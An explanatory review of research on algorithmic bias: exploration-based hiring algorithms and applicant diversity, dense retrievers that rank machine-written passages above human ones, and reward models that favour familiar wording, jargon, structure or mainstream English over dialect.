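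To cover all applicants, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. If recruiters interview one in twenty applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counts as twenty applicants. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the strictest ones should have picked people who were more likely to be hired, but they did not. The method also needs some interviewees of every kind that the algorithms select. Li and colleagues found no selected applicants whose estimated chance of an interview was close to zero, but the estimates for unusual people probably still depend on a few interviews.

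Random assignment also made it possible to study borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. Li and colleagues estimated that the company would hire 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The results for the updating algorithm, 8.5% and 5.6%, are also too imprecise to show a clear difference, so this comparison is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence.

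### Whom the algorithms selected

The recruiters' hiring rate in this table is the actual rate, and the other rates come from the reweighting method. Both algorithms selected the same number of people as the recruiters did.

| Selected by | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Updating algorithm | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
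| UCB algorithm | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool. Compared with the recruiters, the updating algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the UCB algorithm more than doubled it. Women's share rose from 34% under the recruiters to 41% with the updating algorithm and 38% with UCB.

Updating alone seems to have done little for underrepresented applicants. An earlier draft also included a static algorithm, and according to Eastwood, in *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*, the static and updating versions both selected groups that were about 2% Black and less than 5% Hispanic.

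The UCB algorithm beat the recruiters on both diversity and hiring rate, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that firms need not trade one for the other. But most of the improvement in the hiring rate came from using a predictor at all. The exploration bonus lowered the estimated hiring rate by five points relative to the updating algorithm, but among people who were interviewed, UCB did slightly better. We therefore can't tell from the data whether exploration lowered the quality of the candidates selected.

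The racial makeup of the selected group also depends on which features the algorithm uses. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants are common in this pool, so including race had kept their bonuses down. Without that information, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. The hiring rate fell only slightly.

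The estimated hiring rate dropped from 32% to about 10% when the researchers added a quota, which made the updating algorithm match the demographics of the applicant pool within each round of 100. They blame the rigid timing, which forces the firm to choose minority candidates even in rounds where few are strong. This can't easily explain the whole drop. If 13% of places went to Black and Hispanic applicants and the company hired none of them, the rate would fall only to 28%, provided that the other choices stayed as good.

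### When the bonus pays off

The bonus trades some expected quality now for better choices later, so it makes little sense for a firm that hires once. It also requires the firm to record outcomes and retrain the model. In the company's data, Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned over the sixteen months. By the end, the people the two algorithms selected had nearly identical estimated hiring rates.

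The evidence for faster learning comes from simulations. In one, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. The UCB algorithm soon shifted toward them, while the updating algorithm took much longer because it had been selecting so few. When Asian or white applicants improved instead, the updating algorithm learned much faster. When Black or Hispanic applicants became weaker, UCB selected far fewer of them, but still chose a small number so that it could keep learning about them. These changes are extreme, but they show that exploration helps most when the firm is wrong about people it seldom selects.

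A live system might also select fewer unusual applicants than the historical test suggests. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that selects fifty theater majors when recruiters had interviewed only five of them. The algorithm can learn only from those five outcomes, so it stays uncertain and keeps giving theater majors a large bonus. If the company had interviewed all fifty, the bonus would have fallen faster, and the theater majors' scores would have depended more on how well they did.

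The bonus rewards uncertainty, not merit. In the example with three traits, suppose an applicant with all three has an estimated 12% chance of being hired and an applicant with none has a 20% chance. With the bonus, their scores are 0.26 and 0.22, so the applicant with the lower estimated chance gets the interview. What the firm learns may benefit it and future applicants with those traits, but the person who misses the interview loses a chance at the job. The weight of 1.96 strongly affects how often this happens, and Li and colleagues took it from earlier work on bandit algorithms without tuning it to the company.

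The outcome the algorithm predicts also affects what it learns. If interviewers undervalue people with unusual backgrounds, the company will make them fewer offers and the algorithm will lower its estimates for them. Job performance would be a better test, but the researchers had ratings for only 180 of the workers hired. Higher UCB scores tended to go with better ratings and more promotions, though not all of these relationships were statistically significant.

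Shrinkage would still penalize some candidates even if outcomes were unbiased. By exploring, a firm learns what a feature predicts on average, and the bonus fades as it learns. But if a test remains unreliable for individuals with that feature, their estimates will still shrink toward the mean, and strong candidates will miss a high cutoff. These candidates need a better signal, such as the tests tailored to different groups that Aigner and Cain suggested in 1977.

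## Search systems that rank machine-written text above human text

Many search systems rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. Gaps in their training data may help explain this. For each question, people read a few passages and mark the ones that answer it. Training usually treats every other passage in the collection as a wrong answer, although nobody has read most of them.

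### How a dense retriever scores a passage

Unlike a keyword system such as BM25, a dense retriever can match a question to an answer that shares none of its words. It uses an encoder, usually a small language model such as BERT, to turn each token of a passage into a vector, often a list of 768 numbers. Many retrievers then average these into one vector for the whole passage. They encode the query in the same way, and the passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and the query were (1, 2), a passage at (2, 1) would score 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and a passage at (0, 1) would score 1×0 + 2×1 = 2.

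BERT first learns to fill in hidden words, a task known as masked language modeling. Some retrievers then go through unsupervised training, where two excerpts from the same document might count as a match. Finally, developers usually train the retriever on questions and the passages that people marked as relevant to them. The most common source is MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and about 8.8 million passages. The training loss compares the relevant passage d⁺ with other passages d⁻, the negatives:

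loss = −ln [e^s(d⁺) / (e^s(d⁺) + Σ e^s(d⁻))]

Here s is the score. With a single negative, the loss is 0.13 if the relevant passage scores 4 and the negative scores 2, and 0.69 if their scores are equal. Any feature that separates relevant passages from negatives can lower this loss, even if it is unrelated to the question.

### Source bias and how to measure it

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, 2023) introduced the term "source bias" for retrievers' tendency to rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. To test for it, researchers use a language model to rewrite human passages, put both versions in one collection, and check which ranks higher.

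One measure of source bias builds on NDCG, a standard measure of search accuracy. A relevant passage at rank i earns 1/log₂(1 + i) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG is the total divided by the best possible total. NDCG@3 counts only the top three results. Researchers compute it twice from the same ranking, counting only the human passages as relevant the first time and only the machine-written ones the second time:

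Relative Δ = 100 × (human − machine) / ½(human + machine)

If the top result is a relevant human passage for 24% of queries and a relevant machine-written one for 31%, Relative Δ at rank 1 is −25.5. A negative value means the retriever favors machine text. The measure runs from −200 to 200 and can be extreme when a retriever rarely finds anything relevant.

*Data, Not Model* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called ΔNDSR@5, which does not depend on relevance. It weights the top five results by rank, as NDCG does, then subtracts machine text's share of the total weight from human text's share. A value of −0.10 means human text holds 45% of the weight and machine text 55%.

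### The perplexity explanation

Dai suggested that machine-written text is easier to match with a query because it has a more focused meaning and less noise, and proposed adding a constraint against source bias to the training objective. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific cause: retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity. Researchers have also suggested this cause for the choices of language-model judges.

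Wang and colleagues first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable tokens. They had Llama-2-7B-chat rewrite human-written passages at six temperatures from 0 to 1, then measured the rewrites' perplexity with BERT, which predicts each token from the words on both sides of it. Rewrites made at low temperatures had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable. The researchers then scored the rewrites with ANCE, a retriever trained on MS MARCO. In all three data sets, the average score tended to rise as average perplexity fell, with a correlation below −0.8.

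Annotators also compared 360 rewrites with the originals without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they found 356 pairs equally relevant to the query and preferred the machine version in the other four.

The temperature experiment compares machine text with other machine text, so it avoids most of the differences between human and machine writing. But each correlation uses averages over batches of passages, which remove most of the variation between individual passages. Even a correlation of −0.8 is therefore compatible with a tiny effect on any one passage's score.

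To compare machine text with human text, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the suspected cause and has no other way to affect the outcome. Their instrument was the source of the text. A first regression predicts perplexity from the source, and a second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Because there are only two sources, the answer comes down to a ratio:

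effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

All four quantities are averages. If machine versions scored 0.2 higher and had a perplexity 0.4 lower, the effect would be −0.5. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect for six retrievers on relevant passages from three data sets, which cover web search, biomedical research and scholarly papers. Asterisks mark results with p < 0.05. Each retriever has its own scale, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

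| Retriever | DL19 (web) | TREC-COVID (biomedical) | SCIDOCS (scholarly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Ten of the eighteen estimates are negative and significant. On SCIDOCS, only one is.

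The two positive estimates, for RoBERTa and ANCE on TREC-COVID, are hard to reconcile with the theory. They mean that both retrievers gave the machine versions slightly lower scores on average, though both differences could be chance. Yet both clearly favored machine text in their top three results, with Relative Δ values of −48.1 and −33.6. TREC-COVID has about 430 relevant passages per query, so the averages mostly describe passages that never get near the top. An average effect of perplexity can't explain the bias in these two cases.

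### Does rewriting change only perplexity?

The ratio gives the effect of perplexity only if machine rewriting affects scores in no other way. If half of the 0.2 advantage in the example above came from better organization, the true effect of perplexity would be −0.25, but the regression would still give −0.5. The annotators' ratings can't rule this out, because a retriever may respond to features that don't affect relevance and that annotators rightly ignore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of rewriting on meaning need more careful checks.

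Length probably explains part of what the regression attributes to perplexity. In the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, which also contains Llama-2 rewrites, most of the rewrites were shorter than the originals, by an average of up to 19% depending on the data set. When they had Qwen2.5-7B write versions that were longer than the originals instead, the average ΔNDSR@5 for TAS-B shrank from about −0.11 to −0.04, though some of this may be due to the change of model.

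### The gradient argument

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why retrievers might reward predictable text. A gradient shows how a loss responds to small changes, in this case changes to a passage's token vectors. They define the retrieval loss as the negative of the relevance score and prove that, for a relevant passage,

gradient of retrieval loss = K × gradient of language-modeling loss

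where K is a set of positive weights. A small change that makes every token more predictable therefore also raises the passage's score.

The proof assumes that the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant passage point in the same direction. It also assumes that training on relevance hasn't disturbed the match between the encoder and the decoder, the part of BERT that turns vectors back into words. Under these conditions, both gradients point along the passage's averaged vector. The proof also simplifies the decoder and makes the questionable assumption that a complete rewrite is a small change.

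This argument does not depend on which passages people marked as relevant, so if it is right, retrievers that meet its assumptions should favor predictable text whatever data they were trained on.

### Correcting scores for perplexity

The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues subtracts the estimated effect from each score:

corrected score = score − effect × perplexity

The effect is usually negative, so passages gain points in proportion to their perplexity. The method needs no retraining, and a search engine can compute each passage's perplexity in advance. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect for each retriever using 128 pairs of passages from DL19, then applied that estimate to all three data sets.

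The correction moved every retriever toward human text, but often too far or not far enough. On DL19, ANCE's Relative Δ went from −21.0, a preference for machine-written text, to +35.0, a preference for human text. On SCIDOCS, BERT, ANCE and TAS-B had been nearly neutral, between −1.6 and −2.9, and the correction raised them to between +23 and +29. On TREC-COVID, the correction was too weak and left coCondenser at −45.4.

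Search accuracy, measured by NDCG@3 on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by less than two points or rose in 17 of the 18 tests. In the other test, BERT's score on TREC-COVID dropped from 53.7 to 45.9.

The bonus depends only on perplexity, so even a passage full of typing errors gets one. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that machine rewrites may be more coherent and pleasant to read, in which case users might not want a full correction.

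### Retrievers before and after training on relevance

Earlier studies had tested only fully trained retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on relevance labels. They took four retrievers that had only had unsupervised training (E5, Contriever and two versions of AugTriever) and tested them against versions trained on MS MARCO, on human passages from the test's own data set, or on Llama-2's rewrites of those passages. The table gives Relative Δ at rank 1 for SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions).

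| Retriever and test | Before | MS MARCO | Human passages | Machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
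| AugTriever Hybrid All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the eight results were evenly split between favoring human text and favoring machine text. After training, seven favored machine text. Contriever's results switched from favoring human text to favoring machine text on both data sets, going from +19.9 to −25.5 on SciFact.

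The SciFact reversal is uncertain because the test has only 300 queries. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first 83 times and a relevant machine-written one 68 times. Afterwards, the counts were 72 and 93, a lead that could be chance. NQ320K has 7,830 queries, so the swing there from +17.7 to −22.6 is much better evidence.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but three of the eight results moved the other way. The training also made some retrievers much less accurate. AugTriever Hybrid All ranked a relevant passage, human or machine-written, first for 47% of SciFact queries before the training and 9% afterwards. Contriever did not lose accuracy in this way, so its results are the most informative about MS MARCO. It may have avoided the loss because Xion and Nejdl used a publicly released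 version that others had trained.

The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because the retrievers trained on the same questions with passages of the same meaning, and only the wording differed. All eight results are lower after training on machine rewrites. The retrievers seem to have learned to favor the style of the passages marked as relevant in training. Training on NQ320K's human passages also produced a preference for human text in all four retrievers, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient argument.

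Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation more directly by reattaching BERT's word-predicting layer to the trained retrievers and measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever. If low perplexity raises scores, the more predictable passage in a pair should usually get the higher score. This happened about half the time, as expected by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards.

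This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but the test is imperfect because the reattached layer was trained on the vectors of the original BERT. Later training changes those vectors, which could make the perplexity measurements noisy and push the rate toward 50% even if perplexity mattered.

The paper does not test a remedy. Its results suggest that developers could shift the bias by training on different text, but this might replace a preference for machine prose with a preference for one kind of human prose.

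### A shortcut in the relevance labels

People wrote the passages in MS MARCO, so it remained unclear why training on them would make retrievers favor machine text. Huang and colleagues argue that the passages marked as relevant were already more like machine text than the rest.

Huang and colleagues first confirmed the importance of relevance training on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 data sets. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text in 69 of 70 tests. Five general-purpose retrievers, which had also trained on tasks such as classification and clustering, showed no consistent preference, and neither did three unsupervised ones. After the researchers trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, those retrievers favored machine text in 38 of 42 tests. All 13 retrievers date from 2023 or earlier, so these results may not apply to newer ones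 built on large language models.

The results for the general-purpose models also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' inference from their theory that more accurate retrievers have more source bias. Averaged over the 14 data sets, the general-purpose model BGE is slightly more accurate than DRAGON, the most accurate of the five relevance-trained retrievers (NDCG@5 of 0.60 against 0.59), but has almost no source bias (ΔNDSR@5 of −0.01 against −0.09).

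Huang and colleagues measured the perplexity of MS MARCO's passages with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Relevant passages averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest, and Llama-2's rewrites averaged 0.27 lower than the human originals. Both also used slightly more specific vocabulary. Huang and colleagues think this is because relevant passages often come from the main text of edited pages, such as news and encyclopedia articles, while the rest include forum posts, boilerplate and fragments.

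A difference of 0.21 standard deviations is small, but a retriever can still use it as a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label without being what the label is meant to capture. Huang and colleagues show that the best possible score under the usual training loss is, up to a constant for each query,

score = ln [P(content | relevant) / P(content | negative)] + ln [P(style | content, relevant) / P(style | content, negative)]

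where every probability also depends on the query. The first term is about what the passage says. The second disappears only if relevant passages and negatives with the same content have the same style.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant ones are polished but only 40% of the negatives are. A polished passage gets ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 from the second term and a rough one gets −0.41. The rough passage ranks lower unless its content term is at least 0.81 higher, which requires evidence of relevance 2.25 times as strong. Using style this way is statistically sound within the training data because polish predicts the label. It becomes an atypicality penalty when a rough passage answers the question as well as a polished one.

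Perplexity captures very little of this style. Huang and colleagues compared perplexity with scores for about 57.6 million query-passage pairs and found correlations between −0.033 and −0.021 for the five relevance-trained retrievers. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of that variation probably comes from whether a passage is on topic, so a slight advantage could still decide between two versions of the same passage. But with a link this weak, perplexity itself is unlikely to be the main cause of the preference for machine-written text. It is probably a rough marker of a polished style that retrievers also detect in other ways.

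The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about the effect of training on Natural Questions, the data set behind NQ320K. Huang and colleagues found that DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, favored machine text on all 14 data sets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favored human text after training on human passages from NQ320K. The negatives used in training may explain the difference. DPR's included passages that a search had found but that were not the marked answer. Xion and Nejdl describe training on pairs of questions and relevant passages, which usually means that the relevant passages for other questions serve as negatives. Relevant passages and negatives would then have much the same style.

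### Balanced negatives

Huang and colleagues tested this idea by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. A hard negative here is a passage that ranks highly for the question but that nobody marked as relevant. The table shows averages over the 14 data sets.

| Negatives | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
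| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| The closest keyword match among other questions' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

Hard negatives could increase source bias because they are difficult or because their style differs from that of relevant passages. For the last row, Huang and colleagues still searched for difficult negatives, but only among passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions. The bias stayed as low as in the first row, so the difference in style is the likelier cause.

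This remedy lowers search accuracy by about 3% compared with the usual mix in the second row. The loss is larger on some data sets, such as one of arguments on controversial topics, where NDCG@5 falls from 0.418 to 0.396. The benefit is also smaller than it appears in the table, because preferences for human text in some data sets cancel out preferences for machine text in others. When Huang and colleagues ignored the direction of the preference and repeated the training with three random seeds, the average size of the preference was 0.041 to 0.053 in the first condition and 0.085 to 0.099 in the second. By that measure, changing the negatives removed about half of the bias.

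### Removing a direction from the passage vectors

A second remedy works on retrievers that have already been trained. When a language model rewrites a passage, the passage's vector moves. Huang and colleagues found that these movements share a common direction across data sets, similar to the direction from negatives to relevant passages in MS MARCO. Machine rewriting therefore makes a passage's vector slightly more like that of a relevant passage in a retriever trained for relevance.

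The remedy removes this direction from every passage vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

Here n is the average movement, rescaled to length 1. If n pointed along the first axis, the formula would set the first number of every vector to zero. Huang and colleagues estimated n from 1,100 pairs of passages, each time leaving out the data set they were testing.

The average ΔNDSR@5 for ANCE fell to 13% of its original size, but 68% of DRAGON's bias remained. In a direct comparison on five data sets, the method left 51% of the bias, compared with 65% for Wang and colleagues' correction. The method also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by another generator, Qwen3-32B.

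A single direction can't capture everything that rewriting does. In one data set of factual claims, the cosine similarity between a passage's movement and the common direction averaged only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction, and at least one passage moved partly the opposite way.

Huang and colleagues do not report how this method affects search accuracy. This is a serious gap because the direction they remove resembles the one that separates relevant passages from negatives, so removing it could also discard information that helps the retriever find good answers.

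### Niche passages

The same problem can affect human writing even when no machine text competes with it. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a passage's vector, without any query, whether it was the kind of passage people had marked as relevant. The predictions carried over to new passages and were consistent across three retrievers. Relevant passages with low predictions were harder to find than those with high ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared matched passages, but was weaker and less consistent for BM25.

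Passages marked as relevant tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Annotators had often never judged niche, fragmentary or highly technical passages. A fragment may deserve a lower rank if readers can't follow it without its context. But a specialist's page on a rare disease can rank poorly even when it is the best answer to a question, because few pages like it were labeled.

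## Reward models that prefer familiar wording

Annotators who compare two chatbot answers read both, so reward models mostly avoid the problem of unread passages that affects search systems. But annotators may favor familiar wording, and a reward model can also carry over preferences from the language model it was built on.

### Familiarity and liking

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they had heard 32 times than to new ones, though two or eight hearings made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues cite this effect as one reason to expect typicality bias in annotators. They also cite research on processing fluency, which finds that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and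 of higher quality.

Familiarity doesn't always increase liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness* that repeated smelling raised people's ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odors, but not of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations reliably increase liking, but after 30 or more the effect reverses for some kinds of stimuli. A common explanation, described in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, is that people first relax as they learn that something is harmless and then get bored, probably sooner if it is simple.

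In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants preferred fluent portraits, meaning ones that were easy to process, to more challenging ones, but seeing the portraits repeatedly had no detectable effect.

The participants in these experiments weren't comparing chatbot answers. An annotator usually reads an answer only once, so only its vocabulary and phrasing can be familiar. Annotators who read hundreds of answers may also get tired of stock phrases. The psychological findings make typicality bias plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how large it is.

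### Measuring typicality bias in ratings

Zhang and colleagues model an annotator's rating as an answer's real usefulness plus a bonus for typicality:

rating = usefulness + α × log-probability + noise

The log-probability comes from a base model, and a positive α means that annotators have a typicality bias. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then fitted this equation:

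P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)))

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token, which is its surprise with the sign reversed. If α were zero, the probability would be 50% regardless of typicality. The researchers also fitted a version to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio | Change in win probability |
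|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Matched on correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Matched on correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that the odds of winning rise by 42% for each standard deviation of extra typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would therefore win about 59% of the time, and the rival about 41%. The last column gives the difference between these two figures. The matched results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴ with both base models).

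The odds ratios are higher for the full set of pairs even though α is lower. This implies that typicality varied about twice as much across all pairs as across the matched ones, with standard deviations of roughly 1.3 and 0.6 nats per token. In this data, therefore, answers that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in typicality.

### What equal correctness leaves out

One of two equally correct answers may still be more useful because it is clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked. Clear writing is often predictable, so annotators who reward clarity would produce a positive α even if they didn't care about familiarity. Length could have a similar effect, because longer answers give the model more context for predicting each token, and annotators may reasonably find them more thorough. HelpSteer also includes ratings of coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers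 could repeat the test with these held fixed.

The correctness ratings could also hide some of the bias. If fluent text seems more truthful, annotators will sometimes rate a fluent answer as more correct than it is. A typical answer with the same rating as an unusual one would then be slightly less correct on average, and α would understate how much annotators favor typical answers. We can't tell from this data which of these errors is larger. The result is good evidence that people rate typical answers as more helpful than their correctness explains, but an atypicality penalty may account for only part of that difference.

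Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test on 2,500 pairs from each of four more data sets. They counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under each of five base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would be chance. They were lowest for OpenAI's TL;DR, in which people compared summaries. The lowest rate could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about two points.

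This test doesn't control for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been chosen because they were better. Two of the data sets also provide little evidence about people's preferences. Skywork Preference has a mixture of sources, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so the UltraFeedback rates of 57.5% to 60.2% are evidence about a language model's preferences.

### How a small preference can grow

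To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a set of weights that produces a single score, r. Training minimizes this loss on each pair of answers:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

As with search systems, a reward model can lower its loss by favoring any feature that is more common in the chosen answers, whether or not that feature makes an answer better.

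In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how strongly reward models rely on such features. They examined 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork data, which many leading open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list or similar structure, they chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

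The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, changing as little else as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with being preferred), while a reward model favored them (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in more than half of the pairs.

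The jargon result also shows that reward models can favor unusual wording. In one answer about exercise, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The second version is almost certainly harder to predict, although Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure perplexity. If technical vocabulary is slightly more common in preferred answers, a reward model may learn to score it too highly.

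*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose features that a reward model might wrongly favor, then refine the most promising ones. It tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, putting three spaces between words raised an answer's score by an average of 0.41 in one batch of tests, although a language model judge almost always preferred normal spacing. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40. Both changes make text unusual, so we can't predict from low probability alone whether this reward model will raise or lower an answer's score.

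### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, directly tested whether reward models favor common words. They had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then compared the scores with how often each word appears in English. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

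| Question | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment matters because positive words tend to be more common than negative ones. Positive words are also better answers to the first two questions, so a reward model would give common words higher scores even if frequency itself had no effect on its scoring. For the "worst" question, the good answers are negative and therefore tend to be rarer, which hides part of any preference for common words. The controlled analysis can use only words with a sentiment rating, and this smaller sample may also have made an effect harder to detect.

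After the control, the evidence for the two positive questions is weak, especially for "best". The result for "worst" is stronger, and sentiment can't easily explain it. Reward models are supposed to measure qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which have nothing to do with how common a word is, so Christian and colleagues suggest that preferences may carry over from the base model.

The preference for common words has many exceptions. A small reward model built on Gemma 2 ranked "felicity" second for "greatest", ahead of lowercase "love". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a rare word for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own.

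Frequency is also an imperfect measure of typicality here, because "the" is one of the most common words in English but a very unlikely answer from someone who understood the question. A better test would compare equally good answers by how likely each is given the question, which may differ greatly from how common it is in general.

### Dialect in complete answers

The dialect tests by Mire and colleagues are closer to normal use because most of them involve complete answers. The researchers took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American English with software. The software applied ten rules for grammar and word forms, then ten more that changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier checks, speakers of the dialect judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4% of the time. Reviewers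 of the spelling rules rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

Raw scores from different reward models can't be compared because training gives each model its own arbitrary scale. In an extreme example from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the same measure of occupational bias was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another. Mire and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by a standard deviation.

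On the translated answers, d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 in favor of mainstream English across the 17 reward models. If d was calculated using the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and these differences are roughly normal, the mainstream version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the least affected model and 85% for the most affected. The preference for mainstream replies to dialect prompts was slightly weaker, with d from 0.34 to 0.85.

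Effects on the human-written pairs ranged from 0.34 in favor of mainstream English to 0.65 in favor of the dialect. The large effects on translated text may therefore not carry over to answers that dialect speakers wrote themselves.

Reward models were also worse at choosing the better answer when the prompt and both answers were in the dialect. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, from about 78% to 74% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the answer that supplied the PIN higher when it was in the dialect. These figures assume that people would prefer the same answers after translation, which Mire and colleagues checked on only a limited number of examples.

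The reward models that lower their scores most for dialect text aren't always the ones that lose the most accuracy on it. RM-Mistral-7B had the strongest preference for mainstream text on the translated pairs (d = 1.03), but its accuracy fell by only two points, which could be chance. A reward model built on Qwen2 7B lost seven points of accuracy, although its d was only 0.49. The accuracy test compares two answers in the same dialect, so, like the flip rate for resumes, it doesn't detect a penalty that applies equally to both.

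Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because preference data contains little of the dialect. More data in the dialect could help a reward model identify good answers written in it, but the model might still score those answers lower than their mainstream equivalents.

### The style of particular models

Much preference data consists of answers written by language models, so a reward model may also learn to recognize the style of particular models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and 4,800 answers, written by 24 language models. They used ten language models to measure how probable each answer was, and defined its similarity to the style of a model m as

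style = log-probability under m − median log-probability under the other models

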